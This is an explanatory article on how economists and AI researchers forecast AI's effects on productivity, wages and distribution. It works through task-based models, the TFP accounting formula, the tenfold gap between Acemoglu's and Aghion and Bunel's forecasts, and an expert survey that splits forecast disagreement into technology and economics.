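# Economic models of AI rollout: what economists and AI researchers could add to each other's forecasts of productivity and distribution

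## What goes into an economic forecast about AI?

An economic model of AI rollout is a set of equations that turns assumptions about artificial intelligence into figures for output, wages and jobs. Economists build most of these models, but some AI researchers have begun to build their own. The resulting forecasts differ unusually widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) includes forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year. Understanding these forecasts requires a few terms from economics, which are easiest to learn with an example economy small enough to do the sums by hand.

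### A small economy

Suppose an economy has ten workers and some machines, which together produce goods worth $1,000 a day. That is the economy's output, which for a country is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Each worker earns $60 a day, and the owners of the machines receive the remaining $400. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is then 60 percent, which is also the conventional figure for the United States. The rest is the capital share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as output per hour of work, so with an eight-hour day it is $12.50.

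A year later the same ten people work the same hours with 5 percent more machinery, and they produce $1,050. Labour productivity has risen by 5 percent, but some of the rise came simply from having more machines. To find out how much, the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights the growth of each input by its share of total cost and subtracts the result from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

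In the example this is 5 − (0.6 × 0) − (0.4 × 5) = 3 percent. TFP stands for total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually interpret it as technical progress, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in measuring the other terms.

A boom in data centres gives each worker more capital, which Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, calls capital deepening. It can raise labour productivity for years before anyone finds a better way to combine people and machines, which would raise total factor productivity (TFP). Forecasters sometimes quote TFP, labour productivity or GDP, which are not interchangeable.

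Now suppose that over the same year the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent. The workers together receive 57 percent of $1,050, or $598.50, slightly less than before, while the owners' income rises from $400 to $451.50. Output per worker has grown 5 percent, but the average wage has barely changed, because wage growth roughly equals the growth of output per worker plus the growth of the labour share, which here is negative. Forecasting wages therefore requires a forecast of the labour share as well as of output.

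### One occupation in pieces

Most economists who study automation use a task-based model to explain why the labour share would fall. In this model, output comes from many tasks, and each task goes to workers or to capital, whichever is cheaper.

A lawyer in a small firm might review contracts, draft letters, advise clients and argue in court. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, calls contract review a task and the review of one particular contract an instance of that task. The firm chooses between a person and a machine for each instance, so it can use AI on some contracts and not on others.

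Suppose a contract review takes $100 of a lawyer's time. If an AI system can do the whole review for $64, the firm will automate the task by giving it to the AI. The AI could instead flag the unusual clauses so that the lawyer finishes faster and needs only $64 of her time. This is augmentation, in which AI makes the worker who does the task more productive.

The two cases have nearly the same effect on total productivity, because the review costs 36 percent less in both and, to a first approximation, TFP rises by the same amount. Their effects on incomes are very different. A lawyer still receives the $64 under augmentation, but under automation it goes to the system's owners, and lawyers lose the whole $100 of work, not just the $36 the firm saves. They would lose the same $100 if the system cost $99 and the firm saved only $1. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation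 that displaces a lot of work for a small gain "so-so automation".

Automation can also create new work, such as checking what the system produces. No one knows yet how much it will create. Korinek and colleagues try values from no new tasks to one new task for every two that AI takes over.

Augmentation does not guarantee anyone's job either. Sytsma cites a trial in which customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, and the most experienced gained almost nothing. A human still handled every call, but a company with a fixed number of calls would need fewer agents.

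### What stays expensive

Whether that company cuts staff depends on how many more calls it takes on once calls are cheap. Economists measure this kind of response with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily an economy uses more of what has become cheap in place of what has stayed expensive. It is the percentage by which the use of one thing rises relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent.

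If a house-painting job costs $500 for paint and $500 for the painter, and the price of paint halves, the owner may choose an extra coat but still needs the painter to apply it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the owner buys about 40 percent more paint for each hour of the painter's time, and the painter's share of the bill rises from 50 to about 59 percent. When the elasticity is below one, the two goods are poor substitutes, and the share of spending shifts toward the one that did not get cheaper. When it is above one, as is plausible for butter and margarine, spending shifts toward the one that did.

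The painter's work in this example is a weak link, a task that improves slowly and limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. For the law firm, the weak links may be client meetings and court hearings, so a system that reviews a thousand contracts overnight does not let the firm serve a thousand clients.

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity across tasks at 0.5, which means that roughly half of the time saved on a task goes into doing more of it. If AI cuts a lawyer's time per contract by 10 percent, clients order about 5 percent more reviews, and only about 5 percent of her reviewing time becomes free. The value of 0.5 is uncertain. It traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, which is weak evidence about thousands of tasks, and other estimates are above one.

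### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI, in the broad sense, is AI whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy gave the term roughly this meaning in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) preferred it to "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought those terms were poorly defined and might not capture what matters for society.

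There is less agreement on how large an effect must be to qualify. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, collects several proposals. One is output growth of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Another, from the investor Vinod Khosla, is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The draft notes that thresholds like Khosla's are problematic because the list of human tasks changes as machines take tasks over, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800.

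The same three economists published a later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), which sets out nine research challenges, including growth and income distribution. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. American TFP has grown about 1 percent a year since World War II, so this would mean growth of at least 3 to 5 percent a year. The same term is also used for AI that brings 30 percent growth in output, a far higher threshold.

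Other definitions are based on what AI can do instead of its effect on the economy. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes systems advancing towards mastery of all cognitive work that humans can do. AI might match every lawyer and accountant and still leave growth below 5 percent, if building sites and hospital wards hold back the rest of the economy. Forecasters want to know whether this would happen, and a definition based on growth assumes the answer.

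### From capability to income

Every forecast of AI's economic effects depends on the same sequence of assumptions, stated or not: what AI can do, what it costs, how widely people use it, how much they gain per task, how workers and capital move in response, and who receives the income. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, sorts the available data in a similar order, from capabilities to hiring and wages. Knowledge of these steps is spread across several professions, and few people have more than part of it.

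Computer scientists who design tests for AI systems and researchers who collect forecasts of future capabilities study what AI can do. Economists need that knowledge expressed as the affected share of tasks, which is the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, on which AI can be used. They have usually guessed how this share will change, often by assuming it stays fixed. Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts in effect assume that AI will get no better. But AI researchers are also guessing when they convert test scores into an affected share, because the scores alone don't determine it.

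People in AI laboratories and the chip industry know the most about cost. Korinek reports that the computing power used to train leading systems grew about fourfold a year over some fifteen years, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency rose about two and a half times a year. Multiplying the two gives a roughly tenfold annual rise in effective compute. Economists tend to include these trends in broader variables. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, for instance, computers are part of a single stock of capital and have no price of their own.

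Economists and statistical offices know more than AI researchers about how much AI is used. Forecasts need the diffusion share, which is the fraction of times people do an affected task that they use AI for it. According to the Census Bureau, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues start their diffusion share at 10 percent because a firm that has adopted AI uses it for a few tasks and not every time. Economists also have the historical record, which is mostly one of delay. Sytsma notes that factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their plants. AI researchers usually guess how much AI will be used or don't forecast it. Cunningham finds many explicit forecasts of AI capabilities but far fewer of what those capabilities would do to GDP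 or employment.

Neither economists nor AI researchers are the clear experts on the gain per task, meaning how far the cost of doing a task once falls when AI is used. Economists run trials in workplaces, and AI companies have records of what users ask for, but the two kinds of evidence lead to different estimates. Korinek and colleagues use evidence from trials and leading firms to set a starting gain equivalent to a cost reduction of 26 to 36 percent. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude implies a reduction of about 80 percent. Part of the gap may come from the checking and correcting that happens after a conversation ends. Both professions are guessing what the gain will be in 2030.

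Labour economists know a lot about how workers move between jobs. In American survey data for 2010–19, only 19 percent of the unemployed people from management, professional, sales and office jobs who found work moved to another kind of occupation. AI researchers seldom have such figures. But economists often have to guess about capital. They need the elasticity of capital supply, which is how much the capital stock grows when the return on capital rises by one percent. Korinek and colleagues choose a higher value than past saving would suggest. They argue that much of the new capital will be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can put up in a year or two. Their choice therefore depends on economists' judgement about chips, construction and electricity.

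Economists are well equipped to forecast who will receive the income from AI, because they have the national accounts and a theory of how competition affects wages and profits. Competition passes most of the gain on to workers if capital is easy to add, but the owners of capital keep more if it is scarce. One of the main inputs to such a forecast, though, is whether AI products automate work or assist the people doing it. About half of the use of Claude through its chat application looks like automation, compared with three quarters of the use through its interface for programmers. AI developers' views on wages are usually guesses, but they know more than economists about whether the next generation of systems will resemble a chat partner or an unattended worker.

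### Technology and economy in one number

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call forecasts of this kind "unavoidably, joint forecasts" of what AI can do and how it spreads. One reason is that these forecasts multiply several estimates together. If one forecaster thinks AI can do 40 percent of the economy's work and people will use it for a fifth of that work, and another thinks it can do 20 percent and people will use it for two fifths of that, both will conclude that AI does 8 percent of the economy's work. If they also assume the same gain per task, they will publish the same productivity figure, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that they disagree by a factor of two about how much work AI can do.

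The links also depend on one another, which is harder to deal with. The AI system that reviews a contract for $64 replaces a lawyer who costs $100, but not one who costs $40 in a country with lower wages. The amount of automation therefore depends on wages and the cost of capital, and automation changes both, so an AI researcher can't measure it as a technical fact and hand it to an economist. If firms automate so much that computing equipment becomes scarce, its price rises, and at some point the lawyer becomes cheaper than the AI system again.

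Forecasters can simplify the problem by assuming a particular level of AI technology. At a 2025 conference described in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked economists to assume that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and to work out what followed for their own fields. This is a sensible division of labour, but the resulting forecasts are conditional, and someone still has to estimate how likely the assumed technology is. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents both how likely each of three levels of AI progress was by 2030 and what the economy would look like at each.

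## Why do forecasts built on the same formula differ tenfold?

Two papers used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecast 0.66 percent in total, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, forecast 6.8 percent. The economists Haskel and Corrado call the method task accounting and describe it as the prevailing one among forecasts that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Both papers publish all their inputs, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

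### From one task to the whole economy

The economy in the earlier example produces $1,000 of goods a day. If $50 of this goes on contract reviews and AI cuts the cost of a review by 10 percent, the same reviews cost $5 less. The freed workers and machines can make something else worth $5, so output rises to $1,005 with the same labour and capital. TFP has grown by 0.5 percent, the task's share of spending (5 percent) times the fall in its cost (10 percent).

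This calculation ignores how people respond. Clients order more reviews once they are cheaper, lawyers change jobs and other prices move. Hulten's theorem (1978) shows that these responses hardly matter when the change is small. Suppose the cost of a review falls from $100 to $90. Clients were already buying every review worth at least $100 to them, so the extra ones they buy now are worth between $90 and $100. If they bought 100 reviews before and buy 105 now, they save $1,000 on the first 100 and gain only about $25 on the other five. If the cost had fallen by half as much, the saving on the first 100 would be half as large, but the extra gain only about a quarter.

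The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which prices equal costs. If law firms charged far more than a review cost them, each extra review would be worth much more than the resources it used, so the responses would matter.

Adding up the savings on every task gives the general formula:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of total spending × percentage fall in cost)

Nobody knows the fall in cost for every task, so forecasters use averages. Aghion and Bunel write the formula as a product of four numbers:

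TFP gain = affected share of tasks × share of those tasks on which AI pays × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

The last number is needed because trials of AI measure how much of a worker's time it saves, and most tasks also need offices, computers and other capital. If labour makes up 53.5 percent of a task's cost, saving 27 percent of the labour lowers the total cost by 14.4 percent.

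### Two sets of inputs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* is an online tool that compares the published inputs and lets visitors try their own. The two papers from 2024 differ as follows:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share of tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
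| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Before rounding, the four ratios multiply to 10.3. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how much work AI will do, and less from how much it saves each time. No single input explains the whole gap. If Acemoglu changed only the share of affected tasks to 60 percent, his forecast would rise to 2.0 percent. Using only the 50 percent figure for tasks on which AI is profitable would raise it to 1.4 percent, and using only the 40 percent figure for savings would raise it to 1.0 percent.

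Aghion and Bunel are unsure which inputs to use. The lowest and highest values they consider reasonable give estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, a wider range than the gap between the two papers.

### Where the numbers came from

Acemoglu takes his 20 percent from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a catalogue of what American occupations involve. The ratings allowed for software that people might later build on language models. He counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it, and he weighted occupations by their total pay. Aghion and Bunel cite this estimate and a similar one of 18.5 percent for advanced countries, but they choose 60 percent, from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that looked at abilities instead of tasks. A job can require many abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks that AI can't do.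 Much of the threefold gap may therefore come from different definitions rather than different views of AI.

Both estimates date from 2023. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the tasks from short descriptions. AI researchers could improve on both estimates by having current systems attempt a sample of the tasks.

The second input has weaker evidence behind it. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that American firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to all of AI because he had no other source, and he warns that doing so is not a harmless step. Aghion and Bunel object that 23 percent is the share at current costs, so using it in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 50 percent after ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year,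 and about 80 percent if they halve every year. Acemoglu also considered falling costs but thought even 10 percent a year was aggressive, because programming and data cost money too. If costs fall by 10 percent a year, the share is 30 percent and his forecast becomes about 0.9 percent.

AI researchers could help a good deal here, because the 22 percent estimate covers only computing hardware. If software efficiency also grows 2.5-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, and this applies to running AI systems as well as training them, the computing cost of a given result falls by almost 70 percent a year. That would strengthen the objection to the 23 percent, although cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of preparing a firm's data or checking the output.

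Both papers draw on the same three trials for the saving in labour cost. Programmers with a coding assistant finished a small job 56 percent faster, office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and the customer-service agents mentioned earlier worked 14 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers, because their assistant had trained extensively on that kind of job, and averages the other two results to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and use 25 percent for the customer-service agents, who kept improving after their first month with the tool, which raises the average to 40 percent.

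The coding trial used a system based on GPT-3 and the writing trial used GPT-3.5, so researchers could repeat both with much better systems. But repeating them would not show how much people gain in ordinary work. Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants in many trials receive training and instructions to use the tool.

The two papers do not really disagree about the last input. Aghion and Bunel say they took their 57 percent from Acemoglu, whose published paper has 53.5 percent. The higher number seems to come from his draft, since it reproduces the draft's forecast of 0.71 percent, which some commentators still quote. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to the draft in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), wrote that 0.71 percentage points would be plausible as a yearly figure, which is close to what Aghion and Bunel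 expect.

Changing the inputs one at a time also ignores a connection between them. When a firm first finds AI worth using on a task, the AI costs only slightly less than the worker, so the firm saves almost nothing. Cheaper AI therefore adds tasks with small savings, which lower the average saving until costs fall further. Aghion and Bunel raise the share of tasks on which AI is worth using without allowing for this, which may make their forecast too high.

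### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the formula as an approximation to their 2026 scenario model. They assume a labour share of 60 percent throughout and vary the other inputs:

| Scenario | Affected share | Diffusion share | Gain per task (log) | TFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 13.4% |

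The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast in both its inputs and its result. The gain in the extreme scenario is about 20 times as large.

MIT Stone Center cautions that these inputs are defined differently from the earlier ones. The diffusion share measures actual use, while Acemoglu's 23 percent counts tasks on which it would pay to use AI, whether or not firms do so. The gains per task are in logarithms. A log gain of 0.80 means that the cost of a task falls by 55 percent, or that the same money buys 123 percent more, and a reader could mistake these three figures for different assumptions. The labour share also has a different role. Korinek and colleagues need it because tasks done by people account for only 60 percent of spending, whereas Acemoglu uses it to convert a saving in labour cost into a saving in total cost.

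The 2026 scenarios also cover six years, while the earlier forecasts cover ten. MIT Stone Center converts the three scenarios to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year, compared with 0.07 for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. But yearly averages can mislead, because almost all of the change in the scenarios comes after 2027. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the last year, compared with 1 percent without AI.

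The starting values of the scenarios allow a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the affected share at 14 percent, the diffusion share at 10 percent and the log gain between 0.30 and 0.45. With these inputs, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, about half of what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. This is an estimate, not a measurement of productivity, and the affected share comes from records of a single company's model. But if the inputs are roughly right, more than about a doubling of AI use by 2034 would push the gain above his total.

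### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending can shrink, as the paint's did in the house-painting example, so each further saving matters less, but the formula keeps the original share. The resulting error is small. For the extreme scenario, MIT Stone Center gets 14.4 percent by multiplying the inputs and 13.4 percent from the full model.

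A more detailed model still needs good inputs. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) combined similar evidence on tasks with likely adoption rates in a model of many industries that buy from one another. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, between the other two forecasts from 2024.

New products are a more serious omission. A product that doesn't exist yet has no share of spending, so it adds nothing to the sum. Acemoglu acknowledges that new products and tasks were important for the gains from electricity and the internet. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks the AI industry is concentrating on automation and making money from personal data. Some new products may also do harm. In a calculation he calls very speculative, manipulative social media, advertising and cyberattacks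 add 2 percent to GDP but leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent.

The formula also leaves out added capital, because TFP excludes it by definition. To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in proportion to output, which turns his 0.66 percent into 1.16 percent. With a larger investment boom, he gets at most 1.56 percent. Other economists start from investment instead. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*, the announcement of a lecture by Haskel, gives an estimate, based on trends in spending on software, data and research, that AI adds up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

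Neither of the two 2024 papers includes the gains from faster research in its forecast. Acemoglu thought large-scale advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel take the possibility more seriously but do not put a number on it. They expect faster research to raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper tasks raise growth only until AI has spread through the whole economy.

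Some of the omissions make the estimate too high rather than too low. Reorganising firms takes time, as it did with electric motors, and Acemoglu cites a prediction that for digital technologies this can hold back productivity for 20 years or more. This is one reason he treats 0.66 percent as an upper bound. Another is that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, which is much weaker evidence now that 18 percent of firms use it.

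Aghion and Bunel also forecast from past productivity growth, which reflects all these effects together. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year in Europe with electrification in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States with the spread of information technology after 1995. Their other estimate, 0.68 points of TFP growth, would become about 1.2 points of labour productivity growth under Acemoglu's first assumption about capital, so the two methods agree fairly well. But the historical method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as electricity or computers did, which is a large part of what forecasters are trying to estimate.

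### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu's main argument for low inputs is that the trials tested AI on work that suits it unusually well. He calls a task easy to learn if success can be measured reliably and depends in a simple way on what one does. Boiling an egg and writing standard code are easy in this sense. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on many details of the patient's history and there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. AI then has to learn by copying doctors, and Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor and to save little.

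To estimate the effect, he trained a statistical model on 500 hand-labelled tasks and used it to sort all 4,089 affected tasks. About 73 percent of them, weighted by pay, were classified as easy. Keeping service records for equipment was rated almost certainly easy, and interviewing credit card applicants probably hard. No one had measured how much labour cost AI saves on hard tasks, so he assumed 7 percent, half the saving in the customer-service trial. The adjustment lowers his forecast from 0.66 to 0.53 percent.

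This adjustment explains little of the tenfold gap, since dropping it would raise the forecast by only a quarter. The distinction matters more for the 80 percent of tasks that Acemoglu does not count. Someone who thinks AI will learn hard tasks should raise the affected share, which is also the input on which the two papers differ most.

According to AI Frontiers, Korinek replies that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks as computing power and data grow. The article mentions that AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams, but these have answer keys, so they are easy to learn in Acemoglu's sense, however hard people find them. Better evidence would come from work where the right answer is disputed or only becomes clear much later, such as treating a patient over several months.

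AI that only matches the average professional could still save a lot of money. A system that diagnosed coughs as well as an average doctor would do so if it cost a tenth as much. The savings would be small only if AI were also expensive to run or to check on hard tasks. Acemoglu may be right that it will be, but that is a separate claim about costs, which doesn't follow from AI copying average behaviour.

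Acemoglu has kept to his forecast, even though the ratings and trials behind it are now at least three years old. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he expects a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. He also says that really large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence. His inputs help explain why, since TFP would rise by only 14.4 percent even if firms used AI on every task in the economy and saved 27 percent of the labour cost each time. Much larger gains would need AI that can do most tasks at a small fraction of what people cost.

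## Do economists and AI researchers disagree about the technology or about the economy?

The two task-accounting papers from 2024 differed most on how much work AI would do. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) treats this as typical of the whole field. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people's services. If he is right, economists mostly need better forecasts of AI.

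### Fourteen forecasts

Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve put the extra growth from AI below 3 percentage points a year, and most of those start from roughly what language models could already do. In the other two, Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth by assuming that AI can do all human work within 20 years, and a model from Epoch AI, which also ends in nearly full automation, gives 30 percent. This pattern fits Cunningham's claim well. AI Frontiers likewise lists three questions that divide forecasters, the first of which is which jobs AI can automate.

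The collection is weaker evidence than 14 separate opinions would be. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe relies on almost exactly Acemoglu's inputs, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his 23 percent. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity figure from two of the other forecasts and worked out the consequences. At the high end, Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch AI model, has said he does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

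Some forecasts of growth also differ even when they assume similar amounts of AI use. Aghion and Bunel assume that firms use AI on 30 percent of tasks, and estimate that this adds less than one percentage point to annual growth. In the Epoch AI model, world output grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Part of this gap is about technology, because Epoch's AI does whole tasks and keeps getting cheaper. But part is about economics, because investors in the model also put perhaps a tenth of world output into computing.

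The collection contains much less on distribution. Cunningham's table shows no discussion of the labour share for eight of the 14 forecasts, and gives no figure of its future level for any of them.

### The same people on both questions

Few published forecasts separate the technology from the economy, so we can't use them to tell which one economists and AI researchers disagree about. Karger and colleagues asked about both in a survey conducted between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

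Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
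- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios counted AI as having an ability only if it could do the relevant tasks as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They did not specify how widely people would use AI for those tasks.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. According to the summary by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, compared with 61 percent from economists. The two professions hardly disagreed about the technology on average, but people within each profession disagreed a lot. The middle half of economists' estimates for the slow scenario ranged from 17 to 60 percent.

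Respondents then forecast the economy four times, once taking everything into account and once assuming each of the three scenarios. These are the median forecasts for 2050, overall and with rapid progress, in percent:

| | Recent value | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| – if progress is rapid | | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
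| Labour force participation | 62.6 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| – if progress is rapid | | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Wealth held by richest 10% | 71.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| – if progress is rapid | | 80.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

For 2030, economists expected overall growth of 2.5 percent, labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) of 61 percent, and a wealth share of 73 percent. With rapid progress, they expected growth of 3.3 percent, participation of about 59 percent, and a wealth share of 75 percent. They also expected the labour share, about 55 percent on the measure used here, to fall to 50 percent by 2050, or to 45 percent with rapid progress. AI experts expected 40 percent in the rapid case.

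Growth of 3.5 percent would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast. Labour force participation would fall 7 points from its early 2026 level with rapid progress, but only about 3 with slow progress, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference, around 10 million workers, to AI. But no group's median forecast came near 30 percent growth. The reason economists gave most often was that firms took decades to benefit much from electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

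### Splitting the disagreement

To find out what the respondents disagree about, Karger and colleagues split the variance, or spread, of the forecasts by source. The procedure amounts to picking a scenario at random using the average probabilities, picking a forecaster, and then drawing a growth rate from the range that forecaster gave for that scenario. The growth rate can vary because the scenario varies, because forecasters differ, or because each forecaster is unsure.

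Their worked example has two invented forecasters. Ann, as we might call one of them, gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Bob gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 and 2.4 percent. Rapid progress then has an average probability of 25 percent. Weighting each forecaster by the probability they gave, average growth is 7.6 percent with rapid progress and 2.24 percent without, a gap of 5.36 points. Two of the pieces are easy to compute:

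variance between scenarios = 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² ≈ 5.4

part due to disagreement about the scenario = 0.15² × 5.36² ≈ 0.65

Each forecaster's probability lies 0.15 from the average. The choice of scenario accounts for 89 percent of the total variance of about 6.0, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11 percent. Ann and Bob's disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3 percent. They disagree mainly about the technology, as Cunningham would predict.

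The real economists look very different (shares of variance, in percent):

| Source of variance | Ann and Bob | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 7.8 | 78.7 | 56.7 | 79.0 |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 3.1 | 16.1 | 39.7 | 19.0 |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
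| Disagreement about the scenario | 11 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that this is the opposite of what Cunningham claims. Economists who thought rapid AI progress relatively likely had only slightly higher growth forecasts than the rest, which supports their conclusion. But most of the variance comes from individual forecasters being very unsure what growth will be, rather than from disagreement between them.

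The second formula multiplies disagreement about the scenario by the square of the gap in growth between scenarios, and the published shares imply a gap of only about 1 point for the economists. They differ a good deal about how likely rapid progress is, but this hardly affects their forecasts because they expect rapid progress to change growth so little. If they expected it to add about 7 points, and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large. So the result depends on a belief about economics that most of the respondents share and that the forecasters at the top of Cunningham's collection reject.

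The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. This probably matters little for growth in 2030, because the median forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would shift about 1 percent of the variance from disagreement about the economy to disagreement about the technology.

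### Who answered, and about which year

Karger and colleagues invited nearly 4,900 experts, and 147 finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists they had tried to recruit. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, which barely changed the results, but they had too few AI experts to do the same for that group.

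Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters, suggests that people at AI companies who expect the largest effects may have been too busy to take part. Only 30 of the roughly 2,200 people on the industry invitation lists did. The medians omit the views of some prominent insiders. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that growth could reach 10 to 15 percent a year, two or three times what the surveyed AI experts expected even with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, counting a forecast of 30 percent as 10, so that a few outliers would not dominate.

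The scenarios stop at 2030, which is a more serious problem for the 2050 results. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, and in a related survey forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. An economist who thinks AI will stall in 2031 could choose the same scenario and forecast 2.5 percent. The calculation would then classify a disagreement about technology as one about the economy. This problem matters much less for the 2030 results, and Bayesian Investor attributes most of the disagreement about that year to how fast AI spreads.

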